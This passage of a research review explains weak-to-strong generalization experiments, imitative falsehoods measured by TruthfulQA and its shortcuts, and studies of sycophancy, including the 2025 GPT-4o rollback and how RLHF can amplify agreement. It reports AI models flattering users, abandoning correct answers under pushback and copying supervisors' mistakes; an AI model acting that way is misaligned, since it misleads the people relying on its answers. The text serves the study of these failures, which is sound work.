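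Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen every example once. Burns and colleagues estimated the loss by stopping each run when this accuracy was highest, which they call "cheating". This raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on chatbot preferences. They write that, with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small image networks. When data is plentiful, the strong network first corrects the weak network's labels, but further training can undo some of the improvement.

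Burns and colleagues partly countered the copying with a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers. If *w* is the weak label's probability of yes and *s* is the student's current answer rounded to 0 or 1, the student trains toward

(1 − *α*)*w* + *αs*.

Suppose the weak label gives yes a probability of 0.3, while the student leans toward yes. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 0.3. If the student's own answer instead gets a weight of *α* = 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student grows more confident of yes despite the label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students also copied fewer errors, and in a handful of settings they matched the truth more often than they matched the labels they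 had trained on.

The basic effect also appears in open models. The research group EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from a 500-million-parameter model, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss helped on 16 of them, but the gain was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit at this scale. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) says in its summary of the field that weak supervision typically recovers only part of the gap and that plain fine-tuning can overfit the weak supervisor's errors.

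The same model can surpass its weak supervisor on one test and fall to about the supervisor's level on another. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a larger model learned mathematics from a smaller expert model. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.9 to 54.4, above the expert's 51.8. On a test of following precise instructions, plain distillation lowered its score from 26.3 to 25.9, close to the expert's 26.0. The paper describes this drop as consistent with absorbing the expert's limitations, but 0.4 points is too small a change to establish that.

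### When the errors are easy to predict

A human simulator has to predict the raters' mistakes. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied how hard the supervisor's mistakes were to predict while keeping its accuracy the same.

In the first experiment, the supervisor was a linear probe on a language model's activations for science questions. It could use only the first *k* activations, and it labeled 13,000 questions for the student. The student was a probe that could use all the activations, so it could copy the supervisor exactly by giving all but the first *k* a weight of zero. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were right.

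They then made the errors impossible to predict by flipping correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the first supervisor's. This time the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. To see why, take 1,000 similar questions whose correct answer is yes, and suppose 300 have the wrong label at random. The student can't tell which labels are wrong, so it minimizes its loss by giving yes a probability of 70% on every question. That counts as answering yes each time, so it gets all 1,000 right. If the 300 wrong labels belong to the longest questions instead, a student that can detect length lowers its loss further by answering no to those, and it gets only 700 right.

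In a third test, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student's accuracy was close to that of the supervisor without the noise, so the student had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned whole models on the language tasks. They corrupted correct labels in several ways, always with the same number of errors. In one version the errors fell on the longest questions, in another on the questions where a strong model was least sure, and in a third on those where it was confidently right. Recovery varied enormously between versions. Students fitted errors on the longest questions much faster than they fitted a small model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

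In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the weak model's answer to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could fit the labels by repeating that answer, and it learned to do almost nothing else. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, so it was not clearly above zero. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 0.2 means 66% accuracy and a PGR of 0.002 means 60.06%.

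So the advantage of strong students depended on their supervisors being hard to imitate. This makes training less likely to favor the translator, because the predictors ARC worries about would be good at predicting people. A model that can already predict the rater's answer is in much the same position as a model that finds that answer in the prompt. The students had never trained to predict the output of small language models, but Burns and colleagues expect future models to predict human judgments very well, especially if those models train on human text. They therefore warn that their main results may be too optimistic.

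This comparison is limited because ordinary prompts do not state the rater's answer. A sentence that states the answer in the same form every time is about as prominent as a feature can be, and label-free probes likewise followed Alice's opinion much more often when the prompt stated it. With ordinary prompts, the amount of copying should therefore fall somewhere between the main results and the result with the stated answer, but these experiments do not show where.

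The opposite worry is that pretraining made the correct answers too easy to bring out. Text on the internet contains many correct answers to questions like those in the language tasks, but none to questions beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues tested this with image models that had learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet, an older image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, labeled 40,000 pictures. A linear probe trained on those labels reached 64.2% on the better of two such models. With correct labels, a probe on the same model reached 74.9%, so the PGR was 0.42. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a model never saw anyone express. The result does not bear on imitation, because these models had no more practice at predicting AlexNet than the language models had at predicting their supervisors.

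### What weak labels do to the truth inside the model

A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes might still represent the right answers, as the quirky models did. Burns and colleagues checked this on some of the language tasks by fitting linear probes to the student's last layer, with correct labels. Average accuracy was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe | 78% |
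| Fine-tuning on correct labels, without a probe | 82% |

Fine-tuning on flawed labels made the truth easier to read, closing 60% of the distance between the first method and the last. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. Training on a weak supervisor thus moved the model toward the right task while teaching it to give some wrong answers. This suggests that a developer with a few reliable labels could fine-tune on the plentiful weak labels, then fit a simple probe to the reliable ones. The SmartVault's owner has reliable labels only for the easy cases, but the experiment did not test whether a probe fitted to those would work on the hard cases.

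In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyze how weak labels could draw out a feature in this way. They study a two-layer network that must learn the direction in its input on which a reward depends. Pretraining has narrowed the search to an *s*-dimensional subspace of the *d*-dimensional input but has not identified the direction. The strong network draws its training examples almost entirely from this subspace, and a small network that specializes in the task scores them. Awano and Suzuki prove that the strong network then finds the direction in about *s*^{3/2} steps, up to constants and logarithmic factors, whatever *d* is. In their simulation, *d* was 1,024 and *s* was 128, so *s*^{3/2} was about 1,450. Many of the neurons for the task came within a few percent of perfect alignment with the right direction, and the neurons for a related task kept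 what they had learned.

The proof supports the optimists' premise that labels from a weak rater need only point to something the model has nearly learned already, but it does not show that the model would avoid copying the rater's mistakes. Awano and Suzuki assume that the weak network is almost accurate, and their guarantee for the strong network's alignment can be no tighter than the weak network's error. In their account, the strong network surpasses the weak one because it keeps its other abilities.

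If copying depends on salience, making the right task more salient before training on the weak labels should reduce it. Burns and colleagues tested this on chatbot preferences by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, including the answers that raters had ranked worst, without showing it which answers anyone preferred. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the point where accuracy on the true labels peaked, PGR reached 30% to 40%.

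Another remedy resembles a proposal from ARC's contest, which was to train a series of gradually larger predictors. Burns and colleagues had a small model label chess puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labeled puzzles for the next, and so on. Large students then recovered considerably more of the gap than when they learned directly from the smallest model. The same procedure brought only small gains on the language tasks in early tests, and none on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

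### Modeling the supervisor in order to correct it

More recent methods can do far better on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, with a 500-million-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. The best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem and reached 0.97 in five days. The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn the resulting PGR, so the true labels still indirectly guided their search. This would be impossible on problems where nobody knows the correct answers.

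One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, turns the idea of simulating the rater to good use. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of question, then combines each label with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a probability of 70% and the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time on such questions, the probability of A falls to

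(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37,

and the student trains toward B. If the supervisor is right only 55% of the time, the probability of A is

(0.7 × 0.45) / (0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.55) ≈ 0.66,

and the student trains toward A. Here a model of the supervisor's mistakes helps to remove them, because the method keeps that model separate from the answer it trains the student to give. Ordinary training has no such separation.

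Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried this method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they had not elicited the model's opinions properly, because its preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct many labels.

### Which errors a student inherits

EleutherAI offers a simple reading of the results so far. The supervisor's flawed rules fit the labels better than the truth does, so the labels are stronger evidence for those rules, but the student starts with a higher prior probability on the truth. This is the earlier trade-off between the bits a simulator saves on the labels and its extra description length. It explains why accuracy rises and then falls during training, as evidence from the labels accumulates and outweighs the prior.

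Other theorists have studied what a student needs to outperform its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that earlier work assumed the student had: greater capacity than the supervisor, stronger regularization, or early stopping. More labels are not among them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in a simple statistical model, training on biased weak labels does not converge on the truth, however many labels there are.

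Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the most exact account of which errors get through. Think of a supervisor's error as the sum of two parts, *e*₁, which the student is able to represent, and *e*₂, which it is not. For a student that finds the best linear fit to the labels, the average squared errors are

supervisor: |*e*₁|² + |*e*₂|²

student: |*e*₁|² + *A*,

where *A* is the error the student would have with perfect labels. The student filters out *e*₂ and inherits *e*₁ in full, so it beats its supervisor only if |*e*₂|² is greater than *A*.

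For example, suppose the supervisor's error is 10, made up of a large part of 9 and a small part of 1, and *A* is 0.5. If the student cannot represent the large part, its error is 1.5. If it can represent the large part but not the small one, its error is 9.5, even though the supervisor is equally accurate in both cases. This explains why Burns and colleagues saw such different results from labels with the same number of mistakes. In the worst case for the translator, the student can represent everything its raters do, including their mistakes, so *e*₂ is zero and the student inherits every error.

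That seems to contradict the finding that larger students copy less, since they can presumably represent more. The contradiction disappears if the student also pays a penalty for large weights. Li and Cai's formula then multiplies each part of the supervisor's error by

*ℓ* / (*ℓ* + *λ*),

where *ℓ* measures how strongly the student's activations vary in the direction of that error and *λ* is the size of the penalty. With *λ* = 1, an error along a prominent direction with *ℓ* = 9 keeps 90% of its size, and an error along a faint one with *ℓ* = 0.1 keeps 9%. A larger model could therefore represent more kinds of error and still copy fewer, if those errors lie along faint directions. The truth shrinks by the same rule, so the student does best when the truth lies along prominent directions and the raters' mistakes along faint ones.

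More labels weaken the protection. If the total penalty stays fixed while the number of labels grows a hundredfold, the penalty per label falls to 0.01, and the model copies 0.1/0.11, or 91%, of the faint error. Salience delays the copying of a predictable error, but preventing it requires a total penalty that grows in proportion to the number of labels.

Li and Cai study linear students and test their results only on synthetic data, so the formulas can guide expectations about fine-tuned language models but may not describe them exactly. The work still limits what we can conclude from the earlier experiments. A high PGR with a small model as supervisor shows that the student did not pick up that model's errors. It does not predict what the same student would inherit from people, even people as accurate as the small model, because human mistakes may lie along directions that are prominent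 in a model trained on human text.

A developer also cannot tell by inspecting the student's answers whether training has made it more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the questions, the supervisor's labels and the trained student are all identical, and only the truth differs. The student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's in one world (8.25 against 11.25) and higher in the other (4.25 against 3.25). No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two worlds, but correct labels can, and sometimes a few are enough. EleutherAI likewise concluded from its experiments that even when a model generalizes in the desired direction, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

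## Do models repeat common human falsehoods?

Most of the supervisors in those experiments were small models, but people make mistakes too. Language models learn to predict text containing human mistakes long before post-training.

### What text prediction rewards

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that is likely in the text a model trained on. When asked for 1,241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. This isn't an imitative falsehood, because hardly anyone has written it. A better text predictor should therefore make this mistake less often, but repeat popular errors more often.

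Take the question of whether blood type affects personality, which it does not. Suppose that 60 of every 100 training texts that answer this question say yes. A model that gives yes a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.97 bits per text. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 95% has a loss of

0.6 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 2.62 bits,

so training pushes it toward the popular error. And if the developer always takes the most likely answer, the first model says yes every time, although 40% of its sources were right.

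### TruthfulQA in 2021

To measure how often models repeat common human falsehoods, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and finance. They tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is a truthful answer.

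The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

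The larger models were more informative, so small models might score well simply by saying less. But the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compared the probabilities they gave to listed true and false answers. No model did significantly better than guessing on that version. Lin and colleagues had selected questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong, which could also explain why larger models did worse. But GPT-Neo/J also did worse at larger sizes, and the questions had not been selected against it.

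They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into an ordinary trivia question. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions was not the problem. Rewording the original questions made little difference. These results are good evidence that many of the errors came from imitation, at least in models of that generation.

### The benchmark since then

The tendency of larger models to be less truthful did not last. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites follow-up work from 2022 in which truthfulness fell with size and then rose again. In 2025 TruthfulQA's creators released a version with two options per question. According to their announcement, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, larger models no longer seemed to do worse, even without post-training, though the creators were unsure whether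 this held when models wrote their own answers. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably performed close to human level.

Chat models scored well above base models of similar general ability, which the creators attribute to post-training. This is encouraging, but developers may have used questions like these to design the post-training. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also mentions evidence that test questions have ended up in training data.

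Another problem with the multiple-choice scores is that several false options in the original version often paraphrased one another, so a test-taker could guess the answer by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% without using the question. The two-option version removes that trick. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, which suggests that they had not relied on the trick much.

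But other shortcuts remain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the answer pairs alone. It then picked the right answer in 83% of new pairs without seeing any questions. Some of that accuracy may reflect real knowledge, because "blood type has no influence on personality" can be recognized as true without the question.

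In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) ruled out any use of factual knowledge by giving a simple classifier only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and how many negations and hedges it contains. The classifier was right 68.9% of the time. The main giveaway was that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that most reinforced such patterns, leaving 476 on which the classifier's AUROC was only 0.528. They also note that 68.9% beats the top score on a public leaderboard in May 2026, though this is a low bar because the leading model had only 8 billion parameters.

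### Is saying what people believe the default?

A reporter made from a language model starts with parameters from training that rewarded repeating popular errors. In 2021, more capable models repeated these errors more often. If raters share the misconceptions, their labels won't correct them. On this argument, post-training starts from a human simulator, and developers would have to work to get a direct translator.

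The equal-loss condition does not hold here, which is a problem for the argument. In the blood-type example, the truthful answer has a loss 1.65 bits higher per text than the popular one. A model that gives the popular answer has fitted its data better, so its answer is not evidence of which one training would favor if both fitted equally well. Predicting text is also a different task from answering questions. A good predictor has to continue a horoscope as a horoscope, even when the continuation is false. Lin and colleagues were therefore not surprised by the low scores, and recommended fine-tuning with other objectives. Training on questions with checked answers would reward true answers directly.

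A model that gives a popular answer may also represent the correct one, as Armstrong and colleagues found on questions about misconceptions. The default may therefore determine only which of the two answers the model gives, and a modest amount of fine-tuning could change that.

### The truthful persona

Ordinary text does not label which claims are true, so it is not obvious how a model could learn to tell true claims from false ones. Joshi and colleagues propose that it groups truthful sources by the features they share. A health agency and a newspaper, for example, cover different subjects, but they write in a similar style and agree on many facts. The model can use this grouping, called a "truthful persona", to predict what one source would say on a subject where it has seen only the others.

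Joshi and colleagues first tested Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. They fitted linear probes to its activations at the end of each TruthfulQA question, before it began to answer, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe did better than chance but not very well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 65%. They take this as a sign that the model infers from the question what kind of source would be answering.

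Next they fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Although the training and test questions were factually unrelated, training on true answers raised truthfulness from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement. A quarter of the true answers raised truthfulness as much as all of them did, which fits the idea that fine-tuning was selecting a persona Alpaca already had.

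But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca might have learned to reject whatever a question assumes. Results on a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions give this concern some support. Training on true answers raised truthfulness on these questions only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that training on false answers carries over to new questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that training on true answers does.

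In a third experiment, Joshi and colleagues controlled the training data by training small transformers from scratch on equations written by several named "agents". Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 would truly give 5 and falsely give 1. In one dataset, two agents nearly always used the true meanings of all four operators, and another nearly always used the false ones. In a second dataset, each of these agents was truthful about only two operators, so no agent was a reliable source of true equations for all four.

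Both datasets also included agents who used only three of the operators, to test what the model would predict for them on the fourth. In the first dataset, the model predicted true answers for agents who had been truthful about the other three and false answers for those who had not. In the second, it predicted false answers for an agent who had been truthful about all three, because the most similar agent in the data was wrong about the fourth.

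The first model had also computed both the true and the false answer. Probes on its last layer recovered the true answer at least 91% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever agent was speaking. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation succeeded less than 50% of the time. Fine-tuning such a model only needs to change which answer it outputs.

The hypothesis gives optimists a reason to expect a few good labels to have a large effect, but it does not quite describe a direct translator. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field agree on, so a reporter with this persona is still a human simulator, one that predicts what well-informed people would say. They also say it should not generalize to subjects on which the training text contains no truthful statements.

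### Training on mistaken answers

A model trained to imitate people who make mistakes does not always make the same mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts in an invented world. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly. In the earlier *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers trained a model on chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data.

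This works because independent mistakes are spread across many wrong answers. If 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer and the other 80 divide evenly among 40 wrong ones, the right answer appears 20 times and each wrong one only twice. The model has to give its most likely answer, because sampling randomly from its predictions would make it roughly as accurate as a single expert. And if 30 experts share one misconception, that misconception is more common than the right answer, so the model repeats it.

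Krestnikov's small transformers showed the same contrast. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one received 36% of the probability, though it made up only 20% of the solutions. When all the errors followed one false rule, the models preferred whichever solution was more common. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the data, and in 90% when it made up 80%.

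Abreu and colleagues point out that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions. A model can still outperform its sources if experts write mostly about what they know, because better-informed answers are then more common. Raters who label whatever question comes next don't provide this advantage, because they aren't choosing the subjects they know.

If the persona hypothesis is right, a model might treat a mixture of good and bad labels as evidence about what kind of source wrote them. Suppose that truthful sources are right 90% of the time and misinformed ones 10%, and that the model initially considers them equally likely. If eight out of ten labels are correct, the odds in favor of a truthful source are 9⁸ to 9², or about 530,000 to 1, so two scattered mistakes have little effect. But the model may also represent a third kind of source, which is generally truthful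 but wrong about nutrition 90% of the time. Each mistaken label about nutrition favors this source over the truthful one by 9 to 1. Five such mistakes favor it by 59,049 to 1, so the model should copy the error.

Real fine-tuning can be less precise than this. *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024) reports that training models to respond like students, including their mistakes, significantly lowered the models' TruthfulQA scores. Adding special "hallucination tokens" to the training recovered much of the loss, so part of the damage came from the model mixing the student's answers with its own.

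In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with algebra. A student with one common misconception multiplies only the first term in a bracket. Given 5*x* = 2(*x* + 3), the student writes 5*x* = 2*x* + 3 and gets *x* = 1 instead of 2. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on worked solutions containing a single misconception. The models then applied the misconception even to types of problem that a student with it would solve correctly, so they had become neither truthful reporters nor accurate simulators of the student.

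Making as few as 25% of the training examples correct was enough to confine the error to the problems where it applies. The models still made the error on those problems, so the correct examples made them better simulators of the student. When the solutions gave only a wrong final answer, without the steps, the models never reliably learned the misconception, however many examples they saw. Labels alone may therefore pass on fewer procedural mistakes than written explanations do. But student models in the weak-to-strong experiments did pick up other kinds of mistakes from yes-or-no labels alone.

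The proportion of wrong answers also matters, but the evidence on how much is poor. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures that were 10% to 90% correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply as the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then leveled off. The range that matters most for human labels is 10–25% wrong data, and the paper is inconsistent about it. The abstract describes the harm in that range as dramatic, while the results section calls the effect insignificant.

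Ordinary raters' mistakes may also make models worse. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that labels drawn from a model itself gave better results than crowdsourced human labels on Alpaca, a dataset of chat responses. This would happen if models copied the raters' systematic errors, but careless labeling could also explain it.

### Questions that no source answers correctly

TruthfulQA contains only questions that people can settle by checking a reliable source, because someone had to grade the answers. A low score means that a model repeats popular errors even though its training text contained better answers. But a perfect score could come from either a direct translator or a simulator of well-informed people.

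The SmartVault case is different because, when a screen hides the theft, no expert has written down where the diamond is, and no well-informed persona would say that it is gone. A developer could correct every label that repeats a popular misconception and still not know how the reporter will answer in this case.

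## Is sycophancy a sign that models simulate their raters?

Sycophancy is easier to study than questions that no source answers correctly, because the experimenter knows the user's stated belief is false and the model has often given the right answer a moment earlier. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, a model that works out what a person believes and repeats it will score better than one that answers truthfully. On this argument, a chatbot that agrees with its user's false belief is already a human simulator.

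### Ratings that reward agreement

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues tested for sycophancy with multiple-choice questions in which users introduced themselves as holding some view, for example on politics or philosophy. They checked whether the model chose the matching answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, describe a result that fits poorly with the idea that sycophancy is a sign that models simulate their raters. Large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) neither increased nor removed this tendency, even though RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. But a 2023 rerun of one of these tests on OpenAI's base models found almost no sycophancy.

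Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied freer conversations with five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they weren't sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although they could name the right poet when asked.

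To see whether ratings encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, then used those features to predict which response in each pair people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that probability.

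They then examined a preference model used to train Claude 2, which had learned to predict raters' choices. On 266 misconceptions, it preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the truth less reliably on harder misconceptions. These workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from how convincing the false answers were than from a wish to hear agreement.

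OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not report the effect of each change separately.

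Later work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is real but weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far responses validated users' claims in three human preference datasets. Most often, the preferred and rejected responses were equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and 52% of the time in a dataset from five countries. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the claim was true. On false moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favored validation, while the annotators from five countries slightly disfavored it.

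A weak preference can still have a large effect if training pushes on it hard enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat RLHF as reweighting the base model's answers, so that an answer with reward *r* becomes e^{*βr*} times as likely before the probabilities are rescaled. Here *β* measures how hard training pushes. If every agreeing answer has reward *r*₁ and every correction has reward *r*₀, then

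odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^{*β*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)}.

If raters prefer agreement with a false claim 59% of the time, a standard reward model learns to give agreement a reward ln(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36 higher than disagreement. A base model that agrees with the claim 20% of the time will then agree 26% of the time after training with *β* = 1, and about 90% of the time with *β* = 10. A more confident base model, which agrees only 1% of the time, will agree about 28% of the time even with *β* = 10.

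This can happen even when raters prefer corrections on average. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers get 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, gets 4, so the average reward for agreeing is only 0.4. Weak training (*β* = 0.1) makes agreement rarer, but stronger training (*β* = 1) makes it more common, because the exponential then gives much more weight to the charming answers.

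Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of rewarding agreement, using an AI judge instead of people. They picked 20 values likely to make such a judge favor sycophancy, including supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write the grading instructions. For social harmony, the instructions told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with instructions that emphasized a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the value's opposite. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. Rewarding agreement therefore does make a model agree more, though the effect in this experiment was small.

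### Three explanations

Even if ratings cause sycophancy, they need not do so by teaching a model to simulate anyone. There are at least three things a sycophantic model might be doing:

- *Simulating the rater.* The model works out what the rater believes about the question and says that.
- *Treating the user as evidence.* The model takes the user's claim as information about the world, as it would a sentence from a textbook, but gives it too much weight.
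- *Agreeing out of habit.* The model has learned to go along with whoever is talking to it, without estimating what anyone believes or how likely they are to be right.

Much of the training data can't be used to distinguish the rule "say what the rater believes" from the rule "say what the user believes". Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves, as are the people who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT, and the crowd workers behind Anthropic's data chose responses as if they had written the requests. When the rater and the user are the same person, the two rules produce the same answer and so have equal loss, just as the translator and the simulator do on error-free labels.

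The explanations make different predictions elsewhere:

| Situation | Simulating the rater | User as evidence | Habit of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is wrong and the rater knows it | Corrects the user | Moves toward the user's answer | Agrees with the user |
| A more reliable source contradicts the user | Follows whichever one the rater would believe | Follows the source | Agrees with the user |
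| The user objects without giving a reason | Gives in only if the rater would | Gives in mainly when unsure | Gives in even when sure |
| Sycophancy first appears | In training on labels or ratings | In pretraining | In post-training, with or without raters |

### Before and after post-training

Yao and colleagues studied 13 open models from five lineages, each starting with a base model and ending with a released chat model. They separately measured how firmly a model held its answer and how far the user's claim moved it, which a simple count of changed answers mixes together. They measured firmness by the model's lead, which is the log of the ratio of its own answer's probability to the suggested answer's probability. The push is the amount by which the user's claim reduces that lead.

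For example, suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, for a lead of ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1. After the user suggests the wrong answer, the probabilities become 35% and 45%. The lead falls to about −0.25, a push of 1.35, and the model changes its answer. A chat model that starts at 98% and 0.5% has a lead of about 5.3. The same push reduces the lead to about 3.9, so the chat model keeps its answer and looks immune to sycophancy, even though the user influenced it just as much.

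Post-training multiplied the models' leads by between two and twenty. But every base model already moved toward claims in the prompt, and it ranked sources much as its chat version did. Yao and colleagues compared pairs of sources, such as a professor and a stranger who is almost always wrong. Base and chat versions agreed on which source moved them further in 196 of 200 cases. So this kind of deference comes from pretraining, before anyone has rated the model's answers.

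The results were different in conversation. After the model answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models that could take this test mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named a wrong alternative instead, holding an answer firmly did little to stop most released models from switching. Every post-trained version of OLMo 2 abandoned all of the answers it had held most firmly. Only Qwen 2.5's chat model still resisted mainly when it was sure, giving in on about a quarter of its firmest answers.

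Yao and colleagues call this "compliance" because a model weighing evidence would give up a firmly held answer less readily than a loosely held one. In the Tülu 3 lineage, compliance was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, and the preference training that followed reduced it, so preference training is not always the source. These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

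Gupta, Zhang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about misleading cues in the prompt, such as a user's guess or wrongly labeled examples, in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026). Across seven kinds of cue, four of five base models switched to the suggested wrong answer at most 4% as often as their chat versions did. Llama 3.1's base model switched 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for its chat version. However, these counts include only switches from a right answer, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly without the cue had fewer chances to switch. The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base model switched more often than its chat version. This may be because Qwen's developers used chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

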